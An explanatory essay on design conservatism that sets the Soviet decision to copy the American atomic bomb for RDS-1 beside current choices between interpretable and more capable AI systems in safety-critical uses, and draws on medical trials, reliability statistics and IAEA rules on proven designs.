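# Proven designs against more capable untested ones: the first Soviet atomic bomb and the choice of AI architecture in safety-critical work

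## What "proven", "understood", "reliable" and "safe" mean

In the late 1940s the Soviet Union could copy an American atomic bomb that had already worked, or build an untested design of its own that its scientists thought was better. It built the copy, RDS-1. People who put artificial intelligence (AI) into hospitals, aircraft and nuclear plants now face a similar choice between a system with substantial evidence behind it and a more capable one with less.

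Design conservatism is the policy of preferring a proven or well-understood design over a more capable one with less evidence behind it. This is often prudent, but "proven" covers several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others, and a design that has worked well can still hurt people.

### Tested, used, understood

Someone who calls a design proven may mean that people have tested it, have used it for a long time, or understand how it works well enough to predict what it will do. These often go together, but medicine has some clear examples where one is true without another.

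Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is a common painkiller, but nobody is sure how it works. The chemist Harmon Northrop Morse first made it in 1878, American companies have sold it since the 1950s, and Britain alone buys nearly 6,300 tonnes a year, according to *Paracetamol and NSAIDs in Cancer Pain Management*. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* notes that the drug's package insert lists the precise mechanism as "not established". Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues (2026), in *Paracetamol*, describe a leading theory in which the body turns the drug into another compound that acts on several pain pathways in the brain, but researchers have not traced the effect to a single target in humans. Good evidence still supports using the drug for fever and short-term pain, and a doctor can rely on that evidence without a theory of how the drug works.

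Long use was weaker evidence than it seemed. For decades doctors also gave paracetamol for back pain, and guidelines recommended it, largely because of experience and the drug's effect on other kinds of pain. When researchers finally ran a large randomised trial, PACE, patients with acute low back pain did no better on paracetamol than on a placebo in pain, disability, sleep or time to recover. A later pooled analysis put the benefit for back pain at about half a point on a 100-point scale. Many sore backs get better by themselves, so a doctor who prescribes paracetamol and sees patients recover learns very little about whether the drug helped. Nicolas and colleagues want every claim of safety to name the use it covers and the alternative that the drug is safer than. A claim that something works should likewise name the use and the alternative it works better than.

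Partial understanding can also mislead. Some patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, a sign that they are at risk of sudden death, and doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress those beats. The mechanism made sense, but the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes that there was no verified evidence that this saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then gave 755 patients one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 a placebo. The organisers stopped it early, after an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), although *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* records that the drugs successfully suppressed the extra beats. Doctors understood how the drugs affected the heartbeat but had only guessed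 that suppressing the extra beats would help patients survive.

Philosophers of medicine usually use this case to show that evidence from trials is better than evidence about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a different reading by one of them, Holman, who argues that drug-company money had badly biased the research, so the case is a poor basis for ranking the two kinds of evidence in general. Holman may well be right about the ranking, but the doctors' confidence still went well beyond what anyone had checked.

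A proven design has a record of tests or use that supports the claim that it works under stated conditions. A design is well understood if people can explain and predict its behaviour from its workings. Paracetamol is a proven treatment for fever, though how it works is poorly understood. An engineer may understand a new door latch with five moving parts well before it has any record of tests or use.

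### Reliability and safety

Reliability has a settled technical meaning. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary for engineers, defines *reliability* as the probability that an item performs as required over a given interval and under given conditions, which engineers write as R(t₁, t₂). A pump with R(0, 1 year) = 0.99 has a 99% chance of running for a year without failing under the specified pressure and maintenance. Engineers can't use that figure to predict how the pump will perform at twice the pressure.

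Electropedia defines *safety* as freedom from unacceptable risk. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked for some forty years on the safety of computer-controlled systems, defines it in *Engineering a Safer World* as the absence of accidents, by which she means unplanned and unacceptable losses. Neither definition mentions failure, and "freedom from unacceptable harm" is close enough to both.

Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product year after year without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. The plant is reliable but unsafe. If the owners rebuilt it to shut down harmlessly at the slightest odd reading, it might lose half its working days to false alarms, and it would then be safe but unreliable. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it fails into a harmless state, and designing for this often reduces output.

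This conflict is sharper in nuclear weapons. Leveson observes that the most effective protections against accidental detonation, other than not building the bomb, also make it less likely to detonate when intended. A good test record is therefore evidence that a bomb is reliable, but little evidence that it is safe. Similarly, any machine whose designers specified the wrong requirements can kill people even when every part works as specified.

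### Neural networks, and why they are hard to read

Most of the AI systems in dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a very large calculation made of small, simple units called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a "weight", adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. In symbols, a typical layer turns a list of numbers x into σ(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights, b is the list of constants and σ is the fixed rule.

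A computer, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, gives the example of an image network whose early layers may come to respond to edges and its later ones to faces, though no programmer wrote a rule for either. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn".

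People do choose the architecture, which is the system's parts, how they connect and how information passes through them. Most leading AI systems share one architecture, the transformer. Its distinctive part, called attention, lets the model draw on whichever pieces of its input matter most at a given moment. Two networks with identical architectures can behave quite differently because training gave them different weights.

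A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. The term is a little misleading here, because the developer can print out every weight. The difficulty is knowing what the numbers mean. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron for each concept, such as one that activates only for the colour blue. They found some, but far more often a single neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things.

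A popular explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. In a space of d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but when d is large, many more can be nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore give far more than d concepts their own directions, with slight interference between them. Each neuron would then partly represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and they cite work in which neurons still mixed concepts when there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

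Testing a network only from outside doesn't show how it reaches its answers. Two networks may give identical answers to every test question while one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that happens to work on those questions, and the difference shows up when conditions change. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the method itself by tracing the calculation inside the network and altering parts of it to see what changes. Their explanations are often incomplete, and a correct explanation of a behaviour doesn't necessarily give them a way to control it.

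The other option is to avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, which is simple or constrained enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. One example is a scorecard that adds points for age, blood pressure and smoking. A more ambitious kind is the concept bottleneck model, in which a neural network estimates a list of concepts that people chose in advance and bases its output on those estimates. For X-rays, it might first estimate "narrowed joint" and "bone spur", and then grade the disease from those estimates alone, so that a radiologist could see a wrong estimate and correct it. Accuracy often suffers when the list leaves out something that matters. Newer versions recover some of that accuracy by also using information outside the named concepts, but people can't read that information.

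### Written and latent reasoning

A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and most researchers call this written reasoning the model's chain of thought.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until it drowns. A system without written reasoning answered "a sugar cube", then justified that answer line by line. A reasoning system worked through the clues and tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. The first system's justification came after its answer and was no guide to whether the answer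 was right.

A large part of the appeal of written reasoning for dangerous uses is that people can check it while the model is still working. But it may leave out some of the real calculation. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects evidence that a model's internal numbers often indicate whether its answer will be correct before the relevant words appear, and argues that the text is an incomplete record.

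Latent reasoning leaves out the text. It consists of intermediate steps that a model carries out in its internal numbers and never writes out in words. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, set the two side by side. In written reasoning the model computes a large set of internal numbers, boils them down to one token, and continues from there. In latent reasoning it skips the boiling down:

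zₜ₊₁ = Transform(zₜ, Sₜ)

Here z is the current set of internal numbers, S is what the model has stored from earlier steps, and the result goes directly back into the model as the next z. A token carries about 15 bits of information, enough to pick one item from a vocabulary of about 33,000. The internal state in the example has 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits, which is roughly 2,700 times as much. That is an upper limit on the information a step could carry, and it does not mean the model thinks 2,700 times better.

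Reasoning without written steps still has real advantages. *The Latent Space* (2026) describes an experimental method called COCONUT, in which a model can keep several possible lines of reasoning in one internal state, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning has to choose a single next word. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate steps no longer correspond to anything a person can read. Anyone supervising such a model has to interpret its internal numbers instead, which is difficult.

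### Safety-critical uses and four positions

A glossary from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, includes an American definition of safety that lists the relevant harms as death, injury, occupational illness, loss of equipment or property, and damage to the environment. On that basis, a use of AI is safety-critical when a wrong output or a breakdown could lead to serious harm of one of these kinds. The term describes the use rather than the model. In her column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall, where the gun is just as reliable but firing it is less safe. Similarly, the same language model could draft a hospital's newsletter and set its drug doses, but only the second use would be safety-critical.

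The surest way to prevent accidents is never to switch a system on, but most safety-critical systems also have a job to do. In medicine, safety is hard to separate from performance because it is part of the job. A cautious, well-understood diagnostic tool still harms patients if it misses their tumours.

There are roughly four views on this. Some people would use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and suspect that sellers overestimate how much more accurate black-box models are. Others expect that advanced AI will be needed and want developers to build it so that people can inspect it, for example by keeping its reasoning in words. A third group would use the most capable system if it does best in fair tests, even if no one can explain it, much as doctors use paracetamol for fever without fully understanding how it works. Many engineers would use runtime assurance, in which a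 simple, trusted component monitors a complex system and takes over when it nears a safety limit. They then mainly have to prove that the simple component works, including that it has the right limit.

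## The Soviet decision to copy the American atomic bomb

In popular accounts of RDS-1, Soviet physicists already had a lighter and more powerful design, but Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, made them copy the American bomb instead.

This is partly true, but no one had yet worked out the better design when the government chose to copy the American bomb, and the chief designer agreed with the choice.

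### From the sketches to the two tests

In 1943 the Soviet government set up a small nuclear laboratory in Moscow under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Much of what he knew about American work came from spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos and passed its design to Moscow. In *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, Higgins interviewed Yuli Khariton, who became chief designer of the Soviet bomb. Higgins writes that detailed sketches began to reach Khariton shortly before the first American test on 16 July 1945.

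Khariton, by then 89, recalled that the few physicists who could see the sketches argued about what to do with them. They were already working on their own bomb and were reluctant to work on someone else's. The argument ended after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, which showed that atomic bombs worked.

On 20 August 1945 the government created a Special Committee, chaired by Beria, to run the effort. Only two of its nine members were scientists, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). They were Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, perhaps the country's greatest physicist. That November Kapitsa complained in a letter to Stalin that "we forget that the American way is very long and expensive," and compared Beria to a conductor who couldn't read the score. Kapitsa later lost the directorship of his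 institute.

In April 1946 the government set up a secret design bureau, KB-11, in the small town of Sarov, and soon removed the town from all maps. On 21 June the Soviet Council of Ministers (1946) ordered the bureau to develop two versions of "Jet engine S", a code name for the atomic bomb that officials shortened to RDS. The first version was to be ready for a ground test by 1 January 1948 and the second by 1 June 1948.

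KB-11 missed both dates. In February 1948 the Council conceded that the work was new and had run into unforeseen difficulties, and moved the first bomb's deadline to 1 March 1949. KB-11 missed that deadline too, and exploded RDS-1 on 29 August 1949 at a test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. It exploded an improved bomb of Soviet design on 24 September 1951.

RDS-1 weighed 4.7 tonnes, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*, and its yield was 22 kilotons, equal to the energy of 22,000 tonnes of TNT. The 1951 bomb weighed about 3.2 tonnes and yielded about 38 kilotons. Khariton and a fellow physicist, Yuri Smirnov, later described it as nearly half the weight of RDS-1 and twice as powerful, but by these figures it was about a third lighter and 1.7 times as powerful. It still yielded roughly two and a half times as much energy per tonne of bomb,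 a large improvement for a weapon that had to fit in an aircraft.

### Two different bombs called RDS-2

The Council's 1946 resolution covers an RDS-1 and an RDS-2, but that RDS-2 was a different design from the 1951 bomb that historians call by the same name. The shared name has caused much confusion, because it can lead readers to assume that the Soviet Union's own design had already been considered and rejected in 1946.

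The improved Soviet design was not one of the options. The Wilson Center, the research institute that published the resolution in English, explains in its summary that RDS-1 meant an analogue of the bomb the Americans tested in New Mexico, and RDS-2 an analogue of the one they dropped on Hiroshima. Both versions were therefore based on American bombs that had already exploded. The government cancelled the Hiroshima type in 1948, and the name RDS-2 later went to the improved Soviet design.

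It is unclear how far the improved design had progressed by 1945. Khariton told Higgins that he and his colleagues had been working on "our own design" that year, and there is no reason to doubt it, but that work could have been anything from a few calculations to a set of drawings. Khariton and Smirnov dated the first experiments on the more efficient design to the spring of 1948. Four scientists at KB-11, including Lev Altshuler, then argued for it in a report. Altshuler's son, the physicist B. L. Altshuler, dates this "Report of Four" to 1948 in *Soviet Atomic Project and FIAN* (2022), while Khariton and Smirnov date it to 1949. Either way, the report came about two years or more after the resolution.

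In June 1946, the Soviets had to choose between a bomb that had worked and the hope of designing a better one. Most people would choose the bomb that had worked, so we can learn little from this case about how much extra capability someone should give up for a good record.

By early 1949 the choice was harder because the four scientists had calculations and experiments to show that their design was superior. The leadership still went ahead with the copy. This is a better example of design conservatism, but most of the work on the copy was done and KB-11 was badly late, so switching would have been far more disruptive than in 1946. The leadership may just have wanted to finish the project.

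The Soviets also kept working on the better design. In June 1948 the Council of Ministers assigned research on five bombs, RDS-1 to RDS-5. Khariton and Smirnov wrote that the decision to copy made the scientists slow down work on their own design for a time, but did not say by how much. That delay was the main drawback of the cautious approach.

### Who chose the copy

The 1946 resolution is the best evidence of who wanted what, because officials wrote it at the time and for their own use. In it the Council accepts proposals from five men, listing Kurchatov and Khariton first and then three senior managers of the project. Stalin's name is at the bottom. Beria's doesn't appear, but the Council told the bureau to report monthly to the Special Committee, which he chaired and which had discussed the two versions on 18 May.

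Beria certainly knew of the plan and must have accepted it, but the resolution doesn't show whether he demanded it. The list of proposals is also weak evidence of what scientists in Stalin's Soviet Union would have proposed freely, since they could have guessed what Beria wanted. Still, the list is hard to reconcile with the claim that he simply overruled them.

The clearest statement that Beria made the decision comes from the younger Altshuler, who writes that Beria personally chose the copy out of fear. Beria knew better than anyone what Stalin would do to him if the test failed, and would not risk "amateur activity". Altshuler has read widely in the published documents, and the motive is very believable, but he cites no order or minute for the decision. He also says that his father used to ask Khariton why they were building the less perfect bomb and never got an intelligible answer.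 But Khariton would have been evasive whoever had made the decision, because the elder Altshuler did not know about the stolen design and Khariton was not allowed to tell him.

Khariton told Higgins that "it was decided we should copy the Americans," but did not say who decided. He himself supported copying, and in 1992 he told a Russian newspaper that any other course would have been inadmissible at the time.

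Khariton and Smirnov gave their recollections at greater length in *The Khariton version* (1993), which they called a personal historical account. They wrote it during a quarrel. Holloway explained in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that Soviet scientists and intelligence officers had spent five or six years fighting bitterly over who deserved the credit for Soviet nuclear weapons. In a companion piece, *Soviet scientists speak out*, Khariton and Smirnov rejected the idea that the scientists deserved little of it. Khariton therefore had good reason to play down the copying, and his admission of it is quite credible because he made it anyway. His insistence that copying was the only responsible choice deserves a bit more suspicion, because he was defending a decision he had helped carry out.

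Khariton's memory could also be imprecise. He suggested to Higgins that a shortage of bomb material had left Moscow without any atomic bombs between the two tests, but KB-11 had finished a pilot series of five by March 1950. It took the first bombs apart and stored them itself instead of handing them to the armed forces, which may be what he had in mind.

Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) was the first attempt at a comprehensive history, but it is not fully independent of Khariton, because Holloway relied heavily on interviews, including with him. Holloway finished the book before Russia declassified most of the records, and has said that the later documents would change some things in it but not the basic story. Goncharov and Ryabev's *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (2001) is based on documents from 1939 to 1949. Both men were insiders, Goncharov from the weapons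 centre at Sarov and Ryabev from the atomic energy ministry, but a history based on documents is more reliable than memory for dates and orders. It is less useful for what Beria said to Kurchatov in private, which perhaps nobody wrote down.

Kurchatov's own preference is harder to establish. TheArticle's *Stalin’s bomb* reports that he favoured a home-made design and assured Stalin that it would be cheaper, and that Stalin replied that money was no problem. This late retelling may have merged two events. Kapitsa was the one who complained in writing about the expense of the American way, and Holloway describes a meeting in January 1946 at which Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Kurchatov had written in 1943 that the intelligence was of "enormous, invaluable importance", and his name heads the proposals of June 1946. If he had doubts about copying, he had dropped them or kept quiet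 about them by then.

Beria probably did insist on copying the American bomb, in the sense that he wanted the copy and would not have allowed anything else. But the scientists in charge did not want something different, with the exception of Kapitsa. He objected to following the Americans in general and to Beria's management, and there is no sign that he had an alternative design to offer.

### Why they copied it

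Khariton gave Higgins the plainest reason: "here was a plan that had already been tested. It worked." The Americans had exploded bombs of this type in New Mexico and over Nagasaki, and even two successes were more than any Soviet design had.

A failed test would have been a serious setback for the Soviet Union. The country had lost some 27 million people in the war and was now putting a great deal of money and labour into the bomb. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, including miners in East Germany. Bomb material was so scarce in 1949 that a failed test would have wasted a large share of the country's supply. Failure was also politically dangerous, because relations with the United States were getting worse, the American stockpile was growing, and Stalin feared blackmail or even an attack.

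It is uncertain how much time the copy saved. Khariton told Higgins that the stolen plans brought the test forward by two or three years, while other accounts give about one. Copying the design may by itself have saved less than a year. KB-11 had solved its main design problems by January 1949, but the plants did not finish making the material for the bomb until that August. *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project* (Chernyshev, 2025) argues that a decision to speed up the project before August 1945 would hardly have produced a bomb sooner, because the country had almost no uranium. If the design was not holding up the project, a better one that took a few months longer might have delayed the test little or not at all, though the leaders could not have known that in 1946.

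Beria also distrusted nearly everyone. In October 1941 his agents in London sent him a British report that a bomb was feasible. According to Holloway, the report led to no action, partly because Beria suspected a trap. According to a Carnegie Corporation (1995) feature on Holloway's book, Soviet leaders still felt no urgency in 1945, when the Americans were about to test their bomb, and a KGB officer attributed this to Beria's doubts about the intelligence.

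His opinion of the physicists was no higher. According to a story on PBS, when the scientists started up the first Soviet reactor for Beria and the needle of the measuring instrument ran off the scale, he asked, "Is that all?" He then wanted to walk up to the reactor, and became more suspicious when Kurchatov told him it was too dangerous. Copying the American bomb had an advantage for someone this distrustful, because he could check the physicists' and the spies' claims against each other. With an original design, he would have had only the physicists' word.

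Fear also played a part. Beria gave the engineers at a troubled uranium enrichment plant three months to get it working and told them to "prepare rusks", the dried bread that prisoners took to the camps, if they failed. Nobody took minutes, so this account comes from people's memories. In a more famous story, Beria supposedly gave the highest award after the 1949 test to those he would have had shot if the bomb had failed, and the next one down to those who would have received the longest prison terms. Khariton and Smirnov heard a version of this from veterans of the project. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Holloway thinks the story may be apocryphal but is true to how the scientists felt. Khariton told Higgins that he and his colleagues thought there might be a second, secret team ready to replace them if they failed.

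The danger of punishment was real, but failure did not always lead to it. Chernyshev notes that the original 1945 plan scheduled a test for 1947, and that when the project leaders had to move the deadlines, "no harsh punishments followed". Stalin and Beria tolerated the delay, but nobody wanted to find out whether they would also tolerate a bomb that failed.

It's impossible to say how much each of these reasons influenced the decision, because they all favoured copying the American bomb. But the successful American explosions were a better reason than Beria's fear of Stalin, because they were evidence about the design. Beria's fear would have pushed him towards the copy even if the Soviet alternative had been much further along, since he could have been shot for a failure and stood to gain little from a lighter bomb.

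### What the scientists still had to check

Even with a design to copy, the physicists still had to do most of the physics themselves. "We had sketches, but we did not have all the calculations," Khariton told Higgins. He and his colleagues had to redo the calculations, partly to make sure that the Americans had not planted false information, which Kurchatov had worried about from the start. The explosions in 1945 proved that the Americans had a working bomb, but not that the papers in Moscow described it correctly.

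The papers did not cover everything, and KB-11 had to work out some of the bomb for itself. It was small at first. Chernyshev counts 36 researchers and 86 engineers and technicians among its 1,285 staff in 1947. While developing RDS-1, KB-11's staff set off more than 100 tonnes of ordinary explosives in dozens of large experiments and hundreds of smaller ones. They also tested the bomb's systems in drops before the nuclear test. Khariton liked to say that they had to know ten times more than they needed at the time.

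Most of these people did not know they were copying anything. B. L. Altshuler thinks that at the bureau only Khariton, the theorist Yakov Zeldovich and probably one other man knew about the intelligence. Kurchatov also had to conceal it from the physicists in Moscow. According to the Carnegie Corporation's feature, he would suggest a promising line of research at a seminar without saying where he got it, and his colleagues would then investigate it themselves. Many of the bomb's designers learned the truth only in the 1990s and were shocked by it.

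The secrecy was meant to protect the spies, but it also made the checking more convincing. A physicist who reaches the American figure without having seen it provides better evidence than one who knows the figure and tries to confirm it. The test was not perfectly blind, because Kurchatov and Khariton knew the American answers and chose which questions to ask.

Higgins writes that the decision to copy the American bomb split Soviet scientists, but only the handful who knew about it could have argued. Most of the people who went on to design the better bomb didn't know. As far as they could tell, Khariton had picked an inferior design and wouldn't explain why.

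Mikhail Meshcheryakov, one of the observers at the first Soviet atomic test, had watched an American test in the Pacific in 1946 at the Americans' invitation. According to a popular Russian account from the 1990s, Beria telephoned him straight after the Soviet explosion to ask whether it had looked like the American one, before calling Stalin.

### Where the project took its risks

Outside the design of the bomb, the project was not cautious. In 1943 Kurchatov decided to concentrate on a single route to bomb material, while the Americans were pursuing several. Chernyshev, who works at the Sarov weapons centre and is proud of the project, calls this "an extremely risky decision". Kurchatov kept others working on the alternatives, but the first bomb depended on the route he chose.

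The factories were a bigger gamble because, according to Chernyshev, construction of commercial plants often began before the experimental ones had produced reliable data. The government ordered the complex that would house its first production reactor on 1 December 1945, more than a year before the country's first experimental reactor ran on 25 December 1946. Chernyshev thinks the project had enough money and people to make up for gaps in its knowledge by trial and error.

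The production reactor started up in June 1948 and then broke down repeatedly. At the enrichment plant that Beria threatened, the machinery failed from the first day. The plant's scientists asked a group of German specialists for advice, but the Germans admired the plant's scale and couldn't help. Outside chemists eventually suggested changes that got the plant working, but for a while its uranium was still not enriched enough for a bomb, and a second plant had to finish the enrichment.

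Choosing a tested bomb design did not protect the health of the workers who made the material for the bombs. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of them received high doses of radiation, around 1,000 roentgens. Half of those exposed to these doses were girls and young women.

The leaders may have been more cautious about the bomb than about the plants partly because they could not hide or fix a failed test. Engineers could repair a plant that broke down and start it again, though this took time and sometimes killed people. The bomb test was a single event with Beria watching, and the project had very little material for a second try.

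The Soviet government also relied on the design before testing it. On 3 March 1949, almost six months before the test, the Council of Ministers ordered KB-11's assembly plant to produce 20 copies of the bomb a year.

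## The engineering case for proven designs

Beria had personal reasons, including fear of Stalin, to want a bomb design that had already worked. Engineers without those reasons often prefer proven designs too. The main reason is that people find many of a design's problems only when they build and run it, so an untested design tends to look better than it is.

### Paper reactors and real reactors

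The best-known statement of this argument is *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors* (1953) by Hyman Rickover, the US Navy officer who led the development of the first nuclear submarines. It began as an editorial in a reactor engineering journal, though people often call it a memo or quote it as testimony to Congress. It concerned officials who had to choose between reactors without knowing the technology well and kept hearing contradictory claims about them.

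Rickover thought the contradictions came from confusing "academic" reactors with practical ones. An academic reactor is simple, small, cheap and light, and it will be quick to build, mostly from existing parts, but it is not under construction. A practical reactor is being built and is behind schedule. It is large, heavy, complicated and very expensive, and it requires immense effort on apparently trivial problems such as corrosion. A designer working on paper can erase a mistake, but the builder "wears the mistake around his neck". Builders also "speak less and worry more", so officials heard mostly from people who had never had to make their ideas work.

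Rickover's two lists could describe the same reactor a few years apart. Anyone comparing a paper design with a real one should therefore discount the paper design first, though it is hard to know by how much. Rickover gave no figures, and he was not neutral, because he was building a practical reactor himself. A late and expensive reactor can also be a bad one. But the bias he described is plausible, because nobody can list problems they haven't met yet.

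### The nuclear rule on proven designs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for nuclear power, has made the preference for proven designs a formal requirement. Its 2016 standard for plant design, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, states that equipment that matters for safety should "preferably" have a design that has "previously been proven in equivalent applications". Otherwise the equipment must be of high quality and use technology that has been qualified and tested.

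Designers may still depart from established practice, but they must show that the result is safe through research, performance tests with specific pass criteria, or experience from other relevant uses. They must also test the new design as far as practicable before it enters service, and the plant's operators must then monitor it to check that it behaves as expected. Using a proven design avoids most of this work.

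The word "equivalent" matters because a device proven in one setting may need more testing in another. The IAEA's *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft guide to applying the rules to new technology, gives the example of a recombiner, a device that removes hydrogen from the air in a plant. Existing plants use recombiners, but one that sat permanently in a strong radiation field would need extra radiation tests.

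The draft guide also covers AI, with which the nuclear industry has little experience. Under the guide, designers should show that an AI system's failures would not interfere with the plant's basic safety functions (controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the fuel and containing radioactive material). They should also show that using AI would not lower the plant's overall safety. The guide doesn't prohibit AI or require a particular architecture.

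The IAEA is now revising the 2016 standard to cover newer kinds of reactor, such as those cooled by molten salt. According to the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), the general requirements, including the one on proven practice, should stay mainly neutral between technologies.

### The choice as a calculation

The rule doesn't specify how much capability a good record is worth. A simple calculation can help with that. Let p be the probability that a design succeeds, V the value of a success and L the loss from a failure. With the proven design as number 1 and the more capable one as number 2, the proven design is the better choice if

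p₁V₁ − (1 − p₁)L > p₂V₂ − (1 − p₂)L

Suppose the proven design has a 95% chance of success and a success is worth 1. The newer design has an 80% chance, but its success is worth 1.7. These numbers are illustrative, though the improved Soviet bomb of 1951 was about 1.7 times as powerful as RDS-1. If L is the loss from a failure, the proven design has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05L, and the newer one has 1.36 − 0.20L. They are equal when L is 0.41/0.15, or about 2.7, and the proven design is better when L is larger.

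If a failure has a value of −1, the newer design has the higher expected value, 1.16 against 0.90 for the proven one. If a failure has a value of −10, the proven design's expected value is 0.45 and the newer design's is −0.64. The same person could sensibly choose the newer design for sorting post and the proven one for running a reactor.

The choice depends heavily on the gap between the two probabilities. If the newer design's chance of success were 90%, the proven design would be the better choice only if the loss from failure exceeded 11.6. At 95%, the newer design would be better whatever the loss. An enthusiast who overestimates the newer design's chance of success by ten percentage points, as Rickover would expect, can therefore choose wrongly across a wide range of possible losses.

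The formula uses the same L for both designs, which is often unrealistic. People may give a more capable system more to do, so its failures cause more damage. But the calculation unfairly favours a proven diagnostic tool if it leaves out any tumours that the tool misses.

### What four explosions prove

The probabilities have to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is the record. If a design fails with probability q each time, and one use doesn't affect the next, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on q by setting that chance equal to 5%, which gives

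q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With any higher failure probability, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

The Soviets were copying a design that the Americans had exploded four times by mid-1949, without a failure. The first two explosions were in New Mexico and over Nagasaki in 1945, and the other two were at Bikini Atoll in 1946. The three tests of 1948 were of newer designs. Four successes put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 53%. Even a bomb that failed half the time would have a one in sixteen chance of working four times in a row. When the Soviet government ordered the copy in June 1946, the Bikini tests were still a few weeks away and the bound was 78%.

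| Successes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An upper bound is pessimistic, and the best guess is much lower. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for someone who starts with no idea how likely success is. After n successes in n trials, that person should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The paper uses the formula to judge software development methods, but it applies equally well to bombs. Four successes give 5/6, or 83%, and it would take 18 to reach the 95% in the example above.

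Anyone who was 95% sure of the American design in 1949 must therefore have been relying on more than its record. The Soviet physicists had other good grounds for confidence, because they had redone the calculations and tested the bomb's systems separately. Four successes are much stronger evidence if physicists had predicted them from theory than if nobody understands how the device works.

But much of the same physics supported the improved Soviet design. Better understanding raises both p₁ and p₂, and if it closes most of the gap between them, there is less reason to choose the copy. A short record is most useful for ruling out a mistake that the theory missed.

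### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

For long records, the upper bound is very close to 3/n. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, engineers would therefore need about three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 340 years for a thousand.

Aviation regulators do set targets like this. Littlewood and Strigini cite an American requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours. They don't think this is excessive, because a system that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The requirement excludes software faults, though. The committee that wrote the airline industry's software standard didn't trust any available method of estimating the software failure rate,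 so it gave guidelines on good practice instead of a numerical target.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give them only a rough estimate of its reliability.

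One way engineers have tried to get around this is to test a program, fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its programmers removed the first few faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after they had removed 23 faults, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

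Testers find the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing the amount of testing nearly twelvefold increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. They also cite data from large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so each repair leaves some doubt about whether the earlier record still applies.

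Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. The extra versions help, but nobody can measure how much at very low failure rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

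Mathematical proof avoids some of this and has improved greatly since 1993. But a proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, so an engineer who describes the surroundings wrongly can prove that a dangerous system is correct.

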